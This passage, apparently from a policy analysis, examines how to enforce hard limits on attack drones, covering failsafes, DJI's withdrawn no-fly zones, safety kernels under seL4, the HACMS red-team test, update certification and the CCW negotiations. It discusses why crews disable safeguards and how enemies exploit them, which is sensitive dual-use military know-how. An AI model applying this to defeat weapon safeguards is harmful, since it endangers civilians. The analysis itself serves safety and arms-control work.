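| Inside the marked area | A geofence that can hold, return, land or crash the drone | Any control over the charge |
| Within 12 minutes of the start of the search | PX4's maximum flight time, off by default | A count from the start of the search, and a response other than flying home |
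| Only armored vehicles | None | The whole limit |
| One attack | None | The whole limit |

Even the geofence is only a fence on flight, not a fence on attack.

### ArduPilot over Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases far from Ukraine. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones used ArduPilot, and Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that they relied on it for navigation. Footage that Ukraine's security service released shows the software in use, according to a copy of a Verge news item, *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*.

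The use of ArduPilot is therefore well supported, but the extent of the damage is less certain. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* gives a damage figure of 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers at their main airfields, which it attributes to the security service. The service planned the attack, so it had an interest in reporting a high number.

Chris Anderson, a co-creator of ArduPilot, commented under footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." Jason Short, another co-creator, wrote that he would never have predicted this and had just wanted to make flying robots.

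Betaflight is part of the daily fighting, since most drones on both sides run it, according to the Swedish account of Russian drone software.

### What licenses and pledges can prevent

ArduPilot's code of conduct, ArduPilot (2018), commits the project's developers not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that use the software. The project can reject a contributor's code or ban the contributor for breaking this rule. It also forbids AI coding assistants to generate code for the project that supports weaponization.

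These rules apply to people who contribute to the project, so an army that downloads the software doesn't have to accept them. ArduPilot's license, version 3 of the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run and change the program for any purpose. The maintainers of ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, face the same problem with their own licenses. They wrote on Robohub that it is "difficult, if not impossible" to keep people from building weapons with their work.

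In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases*, a user wrote that every day he saw related products in pictures of military drones. A developer replied that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such projects. In another thread, *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW*, someone asked about electronic warfare in Ukraine, and a project member declined to discuss military matters.

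Refusing support makes military work harder, because an army cannot ask the people who know the code best why a failsafe triggered under jamming. But the pledge may also block safeguards. A function that keeps an explosive charge unarmed outside a geofence is code for a weapon, so on a strict reading of the pledge no contributor may write it. Armies will have to write such functions themselves or buy them.

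Under ArduPilot's license, a supplier who delivers drones with an altered version of the software must make the altered source code available to the army that receives them. The army's engineers can then check how the fence works instead of relying on the supplier's description.

Manufacturers disagree about military sales. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out selling its products, which include flight controllers, for weapons or to Russia, but the company cannot always know what a buyer intends or where a reseller sends the goods. Auterion, founded by the creator of PX4, is willing to supply armies in democracies. Its *Code of ethics* promises not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions.

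### Why soldiers change a failsafe

A drone that returns to its launch point may lead the enemy to the crew. GEPRC's drones start their automatic return with a rapid climb, which helps a hobbyist's drone clear trees and buildings but makes a military drone easier to see. An enemy reconnaissance drone can then follow it.

If a drone lands gently behind enemy lines, the enemy may capture it and its computer and copy the design. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy hardware designs within weeks, while encrypted software takes much longer to reproduce.

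Betaflight's default response creates a different problem, because an enemy could bring the drone down by blocking its signal for only two seconds. At 25 m/s, a drone covers 37.5 meters in the 1.5 seconds before its motors stop. If jamming broke the link 500 meters from the target, the motors would stop more than 450 meters short of it, even if the terminal guidance was working.

A battery failsafe also makes little sense on a one-way drone, because it cuts the search short to save energy for a return flight.

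None of these changes allows a drone to attack more kinds of target or a larger area. A commander can approve them without weakening distinction or precautions, as long as the limits on attack stay in place. But a geofence and a link-loss response are often settings in the same program, so a unit that has learned to change one can probably change the other.

### When the enemy can trigger the safeguard

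The Russian group had a strong reason to disable the motor cut-off, since Ukrainian operators were triggering it with false signals, but disabling it led to injuries.

The crews needed a drone that would ignore false stop commands over enemy lines but still obey real ones near its crew. The modified software removed the safeguard, so the drone ignored false commands but could no longer be stopped by a real one near the crew. Having the drone verify that a command came from its own crew might have met both needs, but it would probably have taken longer to develop, and the group was under pressure to publish frequent releases.

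Soldiers cannot ask for such changes to every drone. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces use large numbers of the Mavic, a commercial drone from the Chinese company DJI, but cannot directly influence its development. Customers are just as dependent on the manufacturer when it removes a safeguard they want to keep.

### DJI replaced no-fly zones with warnings

DJI's geofencing used to stop its drones from flying in restricted areas. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, these areas in the United States included airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. From 13 January 2025, DJI's flight app warned users but no longer stopped them from flying there. DJI (2025) calls the new areas "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official FAA maps.

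The change had started in Europe a year earlier. Newsshooter reports that DJI introduced it in Britain and several EU countries in January 2024, then in Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June. The rest of the EU was due to follow in January 2025.

DJI had a defensible reason for the American change, which it linked to the FAA's objectives for Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast their identity and position. Authorities can use these broadcasts to find a pilot who breaks the rules, so the manufacturer does not need to prevent every violation. A hard block can also stop someone who has permission to fly, such as a team inspecting a power plant. But identifying the pilot does not stop a drone already flying toward a runway.

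For hard limits, how DJI made the change matters more than why. Newsshooter describes the original system as a voluntary safety feature, which helps explain why DJI could withdraw it. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the withdrawal came as a software update with new map data, so it also applied to drones that customers already owned. An owner who tested the block in December and again after the January update could have got a different result from the same drone.

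A supplier could likewise remove a military buyer's geofence because other customers complained about it. The contract should therefore require the buyer's approval for any change to a hard limit, and someone should retest the limit after any update that could affect it.

### A limit in a settings menu is a default

A crew, a supplier or the open-source project can change a limit that is stored as an editable setting, and attackers may try to. A comment in OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025) warned that ArduPilot's prominence in the war could attract cyberattacks, but also argued that well-run open projects respond effectively because so many people can inspect the code.

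Some limits are never switched on. In PX4, the flight-time limit and the flight termination function are off until someone enables them, so a supplier can truthfully advertise both on a drone where neither is active. A buyer should ask which limits are active when the drone arrives, what happens when it reaches one, and who can change them. An inspector should then check the drone itself, because its settings may have changed since the supplier answered.

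Restricting access will not be enough if soldiers have a good reason to remove the limit. Suppose a fence needlessly ends one flight in 50 and prevents a wrong attack on one flight in 1,000. A crew that flies ten missions a week would lose about ten flights a year to false alarms, while the fence would prevent a wrong attack about once every two years. The crew might not recognize that case, because it would see only another mission that ended early, and the people the fence protected would probably never know either.

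An army can improve this ratio by reducing false alarms. If the flight log survives, it can also investigate interventions and tell crews when one prevented a wrong attack. Without this feedback, even soldiers who care about civilians have little reason to believe the fence does anything except cause drone losses.

Crews may also accept a limit more readily if it protects them. For example, a monitor could keep the charge unarmed until the drone is well away from the launch site. If that monitor were a separate, tamper-resistant unit that also enforced the limits on area and time, a crew that removed it would lose its own protection. This would help, but the Russian motor cut-off also protected people close to the drones, and the developers disabled it once the enemy learned to trigger it.

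## Keeping the limits apart from the software that is updated

A *safety kernel* is the small, rarely changed part of the hardware and software that enforces the hard limits. It can be a separate unit that crews cannot easily alter. On the example drone, it would contain the monitor, a clock, the stored limits, and the only connection that can arm the charge. The software for flying, navigation and target recognition would stay outside it, so developers could replace all of that software every three weeks without changing the kernel.

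### A fixed program with changeable limits

A commander needs a new boundary for almost every flight. The program that enforces it can stay the same only if it treats the boundary as data, as rocket termination units do with their mission rules. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proves that this can work for software that grants or refuses requests. A single program accepts a request exactly when the stored policy allows it, and the proof covers every policy that a restricted language can express. A new policy changes only the data, so nobody has to repeat the proof. For a drone, the language might contain only polygons, time limits and counts. The proof would then cover any new boundary written in that language, although it could not show that the commander had drawn the boundary in the right place.

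Errors can also arise when engineers turn a written rule into a running program. NASA writes some monitors for experimental drones and rovers in Copilot, a language for stating such rules, and a compiler translates them into C code. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, built a tool that tries to prove, for each translation, that the rule and the C code trigger the same responses to the same inputs. It exposed several errors in Copilot, including one where the C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0. The tool cannot show that the rule itself is right.

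### Three degrees of separation

The cheapest safety kernel is a module that runs on the same processor as the guidance software and checks each command before it takes effect. *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a software module that kept a small drone inside a fence. A person with a game controller stood in for unpredictable software, and the module replaced any command that would have taken the drone across the fence.

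The system also had to handle programs that run late, because a program that hangs produces no command to check. The operating system therefore gave each program a fixed budget of processor time. If the budget was about to run out, a small verified routine made the drone hover. This routine was necessary because the checking software itself sometimes took too long.

A module that enforces hard-coded limits works only while it is intact. Without memory protection, a fault in the guidance software can overwrite it, and an update that replaces the whole program replaces the module too.

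A *partition* gives the safety kernel its own area of memory on a shared processor. The operating system's kernel, the core program that allocates memory and processor time, keeps other programs out of that area. One such kernel, seL4, has about 10,000 lines of C code, few enough for researchers to prove that it behaves as specified. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they also proved that a program running on seL4 can never change data that its permissions do not cover, so faulty recognition software cannot alter the stored boundary.

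The updated software can still send wrong data through any channel the designers have left open. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly. The designers have to schedule the partitions so that the safety kernel always gets its turn to run.

The limits are most separate from the updated software when a second processor alone controls the arming circuit. If an update crashes the main computer or replaces every program on it, the charge still cannot arm without a signal from the second processor. An inspector can check much of this by tracing the wiring, without reading any guidance software. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, proposes a related design in which a second flight controller watches the first and can take over. That would keep a drone flying safely, but the paper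 does not cover arming a weapon.

| Where the safety kernel runs | Faults it stops | Faults that pass through |
|---|---|---|
| Module on the same processor | Unsafe commands, and late ones if each program has a time budget | Overwritten memory, a processor crash, an update that replaces the module |
| Partition under seL4 | Crashes, overwriting and takeovers in other partitions | False data through permitted channels, hardware faults, wrong permissions |
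| Separate processor that controls arming | Any crash or replacement of software on the main computer | False data from shared sensors, faults in the arming circuit, wrongly drawn limits |

The separate processor is the best place for limits on area and time, because comparing a position with a polygon takes very little computing, though the extra hardware adds to the drone's price. A frozen recognition model needs far more computing power, so it would probably have to run in a partition on the main computer. The arming processor could then require a positive result from that model in addition to its own checks.

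### A helicopter with hostile camera software

The best evidence for partitions comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team of professional security testers first attacked both aircraft in their original state. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the quadcopter easily and into the helicopter within an hour, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

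Each aircraft had a flight computer and a mission computer that handled communications and the camera. The engineers installed seL4 on both mission computers. On the quadcopter, they rewrote all flight-control functions in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. On the helicopter, they rewrote the critical communication and control functions, but the flight computer's hardware required a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. The camera software stayed in an ordinary Linux system inside its own partition, and the designers assumed an attacker would take it over.

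Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which was open to all of them, and that vehicle specialists then applied the tools to the helicopter. An army would need a similar handover, since few drone makers employ specialists in mathematical proof.

The red team received the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. For the flight test, it also received full administrator rights inside the helicopter's camera partition. In February 2017, the helicopter flew over Arizona with a safety pilot on board while the camera software tried to divert it into simulated forbidden airspace and a virus from a USB device tried to spread through the mission computer. Both attacks failed. The red team could send false data from the camera partition to the mission management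 software, but it could not get into any other partition. Its assessments found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

Both accounts come from people who built the system, but the testers were outsiders who had already defeated the original version. Their administrator rights gave them more control over the camera partition than a faulty recognition update is likely to have. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that a partition can contain such an update. It is much weaker evidence about false target labels, because the mission software checked the data it received from the camera but nobody tested whether it could tell a tank from a bus.

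In HACMS, Cofer and colleagues also treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it a mistake to restrict what a legitimate user may do with a military drone. Hard limits on attacks cannot rely on that assumption, since they have to hold against the drone's own crew as well.

### Newer work on drones, and what weapons have

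A correctly formatted command from an authorized user can still be dangerous, for example an order to open a parachute while the drone is climbing. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, therefore combined a partition under seL4 with a monitor that checks commands against rules about the drone's state. In simulation, the average message delay rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 with PX4. The example drone flies only 17 centimeters in 6.9 milliseconds, so the delay would hardly affect the enforcement of a boundary. The extra memory, about 46 megabytes, is a bigger obstacle, because the small processors on cheap flight controllers have far less.

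In *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) replaced that monitor with a compact C program intended for such processors, which cut the delay to about a quarter of what it had been, again in simulation. They also describe a fault in which ArduPilot accepted fewer route points than the ground station had announced and flew a mixture of the old and new routes. A safety kernel that loads its boundary point by point could mix old and new limits in the same way, so it should accept either a complete set of limits or none.

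No public source appears to document a fielded low-cost weapon with a partition of this kind. The nearest case is mission software for small military drones, supplied by the American company Collins Aerospace. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that this software ran unchanged in a partition under seL4 during a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The test used a real processor and simulated aircraft, and a behavior monitor was still only planned.

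As part of DARPA's PROVERS program, Collins Aerospace (2024) planned to demonstrate the tools on Launched Effects, a small drone that the US Army launches from a tube. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, PROVERS aims to let developers deliver new functions continuously without lowering assurance. DARPA and the US Air Force are also upgrading the MQ-9 Reaper (Defence Industry Europe, *DARPA and U.S. Air Force launch cyber resilience upgrade for MQ-9 Reaper*), but the Reaper is a large and expensive aircraft. A manufacturer may have built a partition into a cheap weapon without disclosing it, but a buyer should assume there is none until the supplier shows otherwise.

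### Undoing a limit without touching the safety kernel

An update can make a limit useless without changing the safety kernel, because the kernel relies on information and equipment outside it.

Suppose the safety kernel takes the drone's position from the guidance computer. If a new version of the visual navigation software misplaces the drone by 300 meters over snow, the boundary the kernel enforces on the ground moves by 300 meters too. Retraining can undo a whitelist in the same way, if the new model labels some buses as armored vehicles.

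A correct message can also arrive too late. If a larger recognition model slows the main computer and the position reaches the safety kernel two seconds late, the drone has already flown another 50 meters.

Changes to how the drone flies are easy to overlook. Suppose the developers reduce the maximum bank angle of a fixed-wing drone from 45 to 30 degrees to get steadier video. At 25 m/s, its turn radius grows from 64 to 110 meters, so the margin should grow from 106 to 153 meters. If the margin stays the same, the drone could cross its boundary by up to 47 meters even when the safety kernel orders the turn on time. The developers may not know that a margin depended on the old angle.

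### A contract for every input

The remedy is a fixed *contract* between the safety kernel and everything it depends on. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses contracts that state what a component assumes and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. If one component guarantees q whenever p is true, and another guarantees p, the two together guarantee q.

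For the example drone, q could be "the charge is never armed outside the boundary". The assumption p would then include that the drone's position reading is off by at most 30 meters and is no more than half a second old. If the limit were on where the drone flies, p would also have to include a guaranteed braking distance or turn radius. If p depends on software that changes every three weeks, each proof of q is valid only until the next change.

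Fallback controllers also need contracts with the components they rely on. The ground rover in Phan and colleagues' case study returned to a charging station when its battery ran low. Its planning software relied on the trip back taking no more energy than the trip out. Only the fallback version of the navigation software guaranteed this, so both components had to switch to their fallbacks together. Similarly, a safety kernel that orders a drone to turn away from a boundary needs a steering routine that the latest update has not changed.

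The contract should specify the units, coordinate system, maximum error and maximum age of every message. If a message is missing or breaks these terms, the safety kernel withholds arming. The kernel needs its own clock to measure a message's age. If it used the main computer's clock and that clock stopped, old positions would look new and the search time would never run out.

Where possible, the safety kernel should also have its own position source, so that a navigation update cannot move the boundary. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a geofencing unit with a cheap satellite receiver that runs independently of the drone's software. The receiver reports a position only once a second, which accounts for about 1,000 of the 1,033 milliseconds the system needs to respond. At 25 m/s, the full delay adds 26 meters to the margin,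 compared with 12.5 meters for the half-second delay in the earlier calculation. A cheap receiver also fails under jamming, so many drones will still have to use a shared navigation system with an independent check on it.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network steered an aircraft along a runway using camera images. The engineers deliberately trained the network badly, for example on morning images only, and ran it in the afternoon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from satellite signals, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and slowed or stopped the aircraft when it strayed too far from the center line. The monitoring system relied on camera calibration data, so a new camera could affect both the network and the monitors.

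### Who holds the keys

A contract is of little use if anyone can load a different safety kernel. A digital signature lets the drone check who approved a file, though not whether the file contains mistakes. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and the drone checks it with a matching public key that cannot create new signatures. The safety kernel can then reject any program or set of limits that lacks a valid signature. It also has to reject outdated versions, because an old version with a known fault still has a valid signature.

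Other software must not be able to change the keys. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how testers got into an unprotected quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the keys that secured its radio link, and flew it to their own base. Protected settings need the same isolation. A signature on the safety kernel does not protect the longest permitted search time if that setting is in the flight stack's ordinary menu.

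If the manufacturer alone holds the signing key, it can fix faults quickly, but it can also loosen a limit without asking anyone, as DJI did with its no-fly zones. If the unit holds the key, it can sign its own exceptions, so the limit is only a default. A ministry is further from the pressure of a particular attack, but it may work too slowly, and it could widen the limits for a whole army at once.

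Splitting the authority to sign changes is probably best. A safety office in the ministry and the manufacturer would both have to sign any change to the safety kernel or to its outer bounds, such as the longest search time a commander may choose. The manufacturer alone would sign guidance updates, which the safety kernel would still treat as untrusted. The commander would sign the boundary and time limit for each flight, and the safety kernel would reject any that exceeded the outer bounds.

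This arrangement also needs a quick way to repair the safety kernel. If the enemy learns to trigger a safeguard and the ministry takes three months to approve a fix, soldiers have the same reason to remove the safeguard as the Russian group had to remove the motor cut-off, and signatures cannot stop them from replacing the hardware.

### A new model and a new camera

Suppose the next update gives the multirotor from the braking example a new recognition model and a new camera. The new camera makes the drone 5 percent heavier and has twice as many pixels per degree as the old one. The safety kernel runs on a separate processor with its own clock and satellite receiver, and neither the kernel nor the wiring changes. A frozen recognition model and a size check must also approve each target, and both use the camera's pictures.

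| Assumption | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The search ends after 720 seconds | Survives | The clock and the stored limit are the same |
| The charge cannot arm without the safety kernel's signal | Survives | The arming circuit is the same |
| The stored boundary is the one the commander approved | Survives | The signature check is the same |
| The position error is at most 30 meters | Recheck | The camera's electronics may disturb the satellite receiver |
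| The drone can stop within 62.5 meters | Recheck | The drone is heavier |
| Messages arrive within half a second | Recheck | The main computer has larger pictures to process |
| The size check rejects people | Recheck | It converts pixels into meters |
| The frozen model rarely accepts civilian vehicles | Recheck | Testers measured this with the old camera |
| The main model rarely accepts civilian vehicles | Recheck | The model is new |

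If the motors brake with the same force as before, the stopping distance grows by 5 percent, to 65.6 meters. A drone that still starts to brake 63.5 meters from the boundary would stop about 2 meters outside it.

The size check could fail more seriously. It multiplies an object's height in pixels by the angle each pixel covers and by the distance to the object. A person 1.7 meters tall and 100 meters away fills 17 pixels if each covers one thousandth of a radian. With the new camera, the same person fills 34 pixels. If the size check still uses the old angle, it calculates a height of 3.4 meters, which is above the 2-meter minimum meant to exclude people.

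If the developers had replaced only the recognition model, they would have had to recheck just the message timing and the new model's error rate. The camera accounts for all the other rechecks, even though it contains no targeting software.

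## Approving an update without testing everything again

In the camera example, engineers had to recheck only six of nine assumptions. One proposal bases an approval system on this idea. An army would certify the operating envelope and its enforcement once, then let developers freely change the software that operates within it. Rocket ranges similarly approve a termination system and rarely look at guidance updates. The proposal would suit a three-week update cycle, but it works only if nothing in the certificate depends on the software that changes.

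### The argument, claim by claim

The proposal depends on four claims:

1. Anything the drone does inside the envelope is acceptable.
2. The safety kernel keeps the drone inside the envelope as long as certain assumptions hold, for example about braking distance and position error.
3. Those assumptions were true of the drone that the testers certified.
4. The update changes neither the safety kernel nor anything the assumptions describe.

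If all four are true, the updated drone is as acceptable as the certified one, and nobody has to repeat the tests.

The claim about the safety kernel has the best support. As with the simplex architecture, engineers can prove it mathematically without knowing how the updated software works.

But the proof does depend on how fast the vehicle can fly and how often the monitor checks it. In the NASA geofence, the fixed-wing version of the example drone needed a ring 140 meters wide between the inner and outer circles. If an update raises the drone's top speed from 25 to 30 m/s, the ring has to be almost 200 meters wide. With the old ring, the drone could fly up to about 60 meters outside its permitted area, even though the safety kernel is unchanged and works correctly.

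Engineers may not know all their assumptions until they attempt the proof. Slagel and colleagues, who analyzed that geofence, also studied a drone that follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While working on the proof, they found that it required a maximum time between checks, equal to the difference between the highest and lowest speeds divided by the braking rate. For speeds of 15 to 25 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², that is two seconds. An update that overloads the processor could delay checks beyond this limit. The certificate should therefore list every assumption the proof used, with its value, so that engineers can check each update against the list.

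An update can also break the claim that anything inside the envelope is acceptable, and no proof about the safety kernel would detect this.

### Why full testing cannot keep pace

Suppose a drone behaves correctly on a share R of its flights. The chance that it gets through n independent flights without an error is Rⁿ. To show a reliability of at least R with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough error-free flights to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

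n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The table applies this to the example drone, with 17 updates a year and 12 minutes per flight.

| Reliability to show | Error-free flights per version | Flights per year | Flight hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 493 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 5,083 | 1,017 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 50,915 | 10,183 |

Flying many drones at once reduces the calendar time, but the formula assumes that flights are independent, and flights over the same field on the same afternoon are hardly that.

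A test that allows no errors also rejects many good versions. A version that errs on one flight in 10,000 is ten times better than the strictest row requires, but it has a 26 percent chance of at least one error in 2,995 flights. If every update were this good, the army would still reject about four of the 17 each year. Allowing one error would reduce these rejections but raise the number of flights to about 4,740 per version.

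The 29 flights in the first row are affordable and useful for catching gross faults. A test of this size would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs on one flight in ten, but it would have about a 75 percent chance of missing one that occurs on one flight in a hundred (0.99^29 ≈ 0.75).

### What recordings and simulation can replace

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For a recognition model, developers can replay recorded footage through the old and new versions, which takes computing time but no flights. With recordings of 25,000 different civilian vehicles, a version that falsely accepts 0.1 percent would accept about 25, and one that falsely accepts 0.3 percent would accept about 75. A test of this size is very unlikely to miss that difference, whereas a test on 1,000 vehicles missed it about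 a fifth of the time.

Recorded footage cannot show vehicles the enemy has repainted since it was made. It is also fixed to the flight path of the drone that recorded it, while a new version might turn toward a different object and see it from another angle. If developers see the results every three weeks and retrain until the model passes, they gradually fit the model to the test. A safety office should therefore keep some of the footage secret from them and replace it regularly.

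Simulation can include situations that are rare or dangerous in flight, such as losing the satellite signal during a turn near the boundary. It works well for testing the safety kernel because position and timing are easy to simulate. It gives weaker evidence about target recognition, since even a million simulated flights will not reveal that the system confuses tractors with tanks if the simulated tractors don't look like real ones.

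Governments disagreed about simulation at the Geneva talks in September 2026. According to the United Nations record, Ukraine's delegate said that realistic simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulation only "when necessary", because other methods might establish how a weapon will perform. Each position is reasonable for some updates. A change to the clock doesn't need simulation, but a new recognition model needs evidence from conditions close to those in which the weapon will fly.

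Even excellent test results for a model do not show that the whole drone behaves correctly. Zheng and colleagues point out that information can be lost or altered at each step from sensor to physical action. A recognition model may label every vehicle correctly in a replay and still cause a wrong attack if its label reaches the steering software after the drone has turned toward something else. Some tests of each version therefore have to run on the complete drone, with its real processor and camera.

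### Three kinds of update

If full testing is impossible, approvers have to focus the available tests on what the update may have changed. They can use the declared assumptions to sort updates.

| What the update affects | Example | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the envelope's assumptions | A new layout for the pilot's screen | Automated regression tests and notice to the safety office | The manufacturer |
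| A declared assumption | A higher top speed, a new camera, or a retrained model whose error rate the certificate relies on | A new test of that assumption, then a wider margin or a narrower envelope if it no longer holds | The safety office, with a legal adviser if targeting may change |
| The safety kernel | A new boundary algorithm | A new proof and new tests of the kernel and every limit it enforces | The safety office and the manufacturer together |

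The manufacturer has an interest in describing every update as harmless, so an update should count as affecting an assumption until measurements show otherwise. Many of these measurements can be automated, including those of top speed, turn radius and the age of position messages. The safety office can repeat a random sample of them and withdraw the manufacturer's right to release updates if the results don't match.

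Engineers should compare each version with the certified values, not with the previous version. Suppose every update raises the multirotor's top speed by 1 percent, which looks negligible each time. After 17 updates, the top speed has risen from 25 to 29.6 m/s and the stopping distance from 62.5 to about 88 meters. If the drone still starts braking 63.5 meters from the boundary, it will stop about 24 meters outside it.

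Retraining is the difficult case because, if the certificate relies on the recognition model's error rate, every retraining affects a declared assumption and requires new tests. With a three-week cycle, most updates could need such tests. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the written assumptions about a learned component and revising them along with the model, its training data and the conditions of use. This is sensible, but it means a certificate cannot cover the recognition model permanently. Only the part of the certificate about position, time and arming can stay fixed for years.

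Releasing an update in stages adds some protection against faults that the tests miss. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a paper from a company that sells automation software, cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. Drones have the same problem. If a new model mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks, every drone running it will do so. A few units could fly the new version over evacuated ground for several days before the rest receive it. This takes time, but much less than repeating the full test.

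### Existing rules for changed weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already requires some retesting. Any change after initial operational testing must go through verification and further testing to ensure that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for regression tests, automated where feasible, that also identify new operating modes, which then need additional testing. A weapon may also need a new review by senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those they approved.

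These rules fit the proposal fairly well, because they focus retesting on safety features and new modes. They are less suited to retraining, because a retrained model can keep the same modes (search, approach, attack) but choose different objects in each. Whether its algorithms now "differ substantially" is a matter of judgment.

The law has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The article does not define when a modified weapon becomes new. The ICRC's guide to these reviews includes modified weapons, which is the better reading, since a state could otherwise review a harmless version and then change it.

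The CCW talks tried to close this gap with the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which called for a review of any modification with "a significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement, or on the weapon's anticipated effects. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants at a consultation in January objected that the draft only recommended legal reviews and tests, and a few wanted modifications to trigger new training and technical support.

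By September, delegates were debating which adjective should describe the impact. Britain proposed "material impact" because legal reviewers are more familiar with materiality. According to the United Nations record, the Chair adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September, saying that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. The word "material" doesn't specify how to measure an impact. A developer might consider a rise in false acceptance from 0.1 to 0.3 percent immaterial, even though it raised the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle from about 28 to 55 percent in the earlier example of a town with 2,000 civilian vehicles. The specification should therefore define materiality by the share of wrong attacks in the places where the army intends to use the drone.

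Other objections concerned the clause itself. According to the United Nations record of that afternoon, the United States said it could not accept the clause. Britain complained that the wording required a review of whether the modification complied with the law, rather than whether the modified weapon could still be used lawfully. Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central" and suggested that it refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a weapon can be used lawfully. Brazil's suggestion fits a hard limit best. Under it, the review would define the lawful operating envelope, and any update that might shrink that envelope would need a new review.

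It is unclear whether the clause is in the adopted report. On the last afternoon, according to the United Nations, Türkiye's delegate still referred to legal reviews in paragraph 37 but did not mention modifications. At a later meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria regretted that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not say which paragraphs. If the clause is missing, it could return during the two further years of work on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that, after the November conference, the ICRC again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would make each new model's behavior a legal question with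 or without the clause.

### How regulators approve changing medical software and cars

Since December 2022, American law has allowed makers of medical devices to get future changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

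For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if each version detects at least as many strokes as the last one on a fixed set of scans. The software would have to keep the same purpose, so the manufacturer could not use the plan to turn it into a tumor detector.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates to vehicles. An authority audits how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer must then assess whether each update affects a system covered by the vehicle's approval, such as braking or steering. If it might, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which decides whether the existing approval is still enough. The manufacturer can release other updates without a new approval.

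The vehicle rule is a good model for sorting drone updates, and the medical rule is a better model for retraining. Neither lets the manufacturer change software freely. A retrained medical model still has to pass the tests in its plan, and a car's brakes have to meet the braking rules whichever software version they run. A military plan could similarly authorize in advance the retraining of a model to recognize tanks under snow, with fixed limits on false acceptance and a secret set of test footage, but it would not cover adding trucks to the whitelist.

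Both precedents also rely on conditions that an army lacks. A hospital can compare the software's result with a later diagnosis, and a carmaker hears from garages and injured drivers. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines may leave its developers with no evidence of the error. Medical and vehicle regulators are independent of the manufacturers. An enemy, unlike an illness, can change its appearance to deceive the software, so a military plan would need an expiry date, perhaps a few months away, after which the safety office would have to confirm that the test footage still resembles the battlefield.

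### Whom the drone hits inside the envelope

The main objection to certifying only the envelope is that the envelope limits where and when the drone can attack, but the updated software selects the targets. The December draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A boundary and a timer limit the effects, but they don't let a commander anticipate which vehicle the drone will hit.

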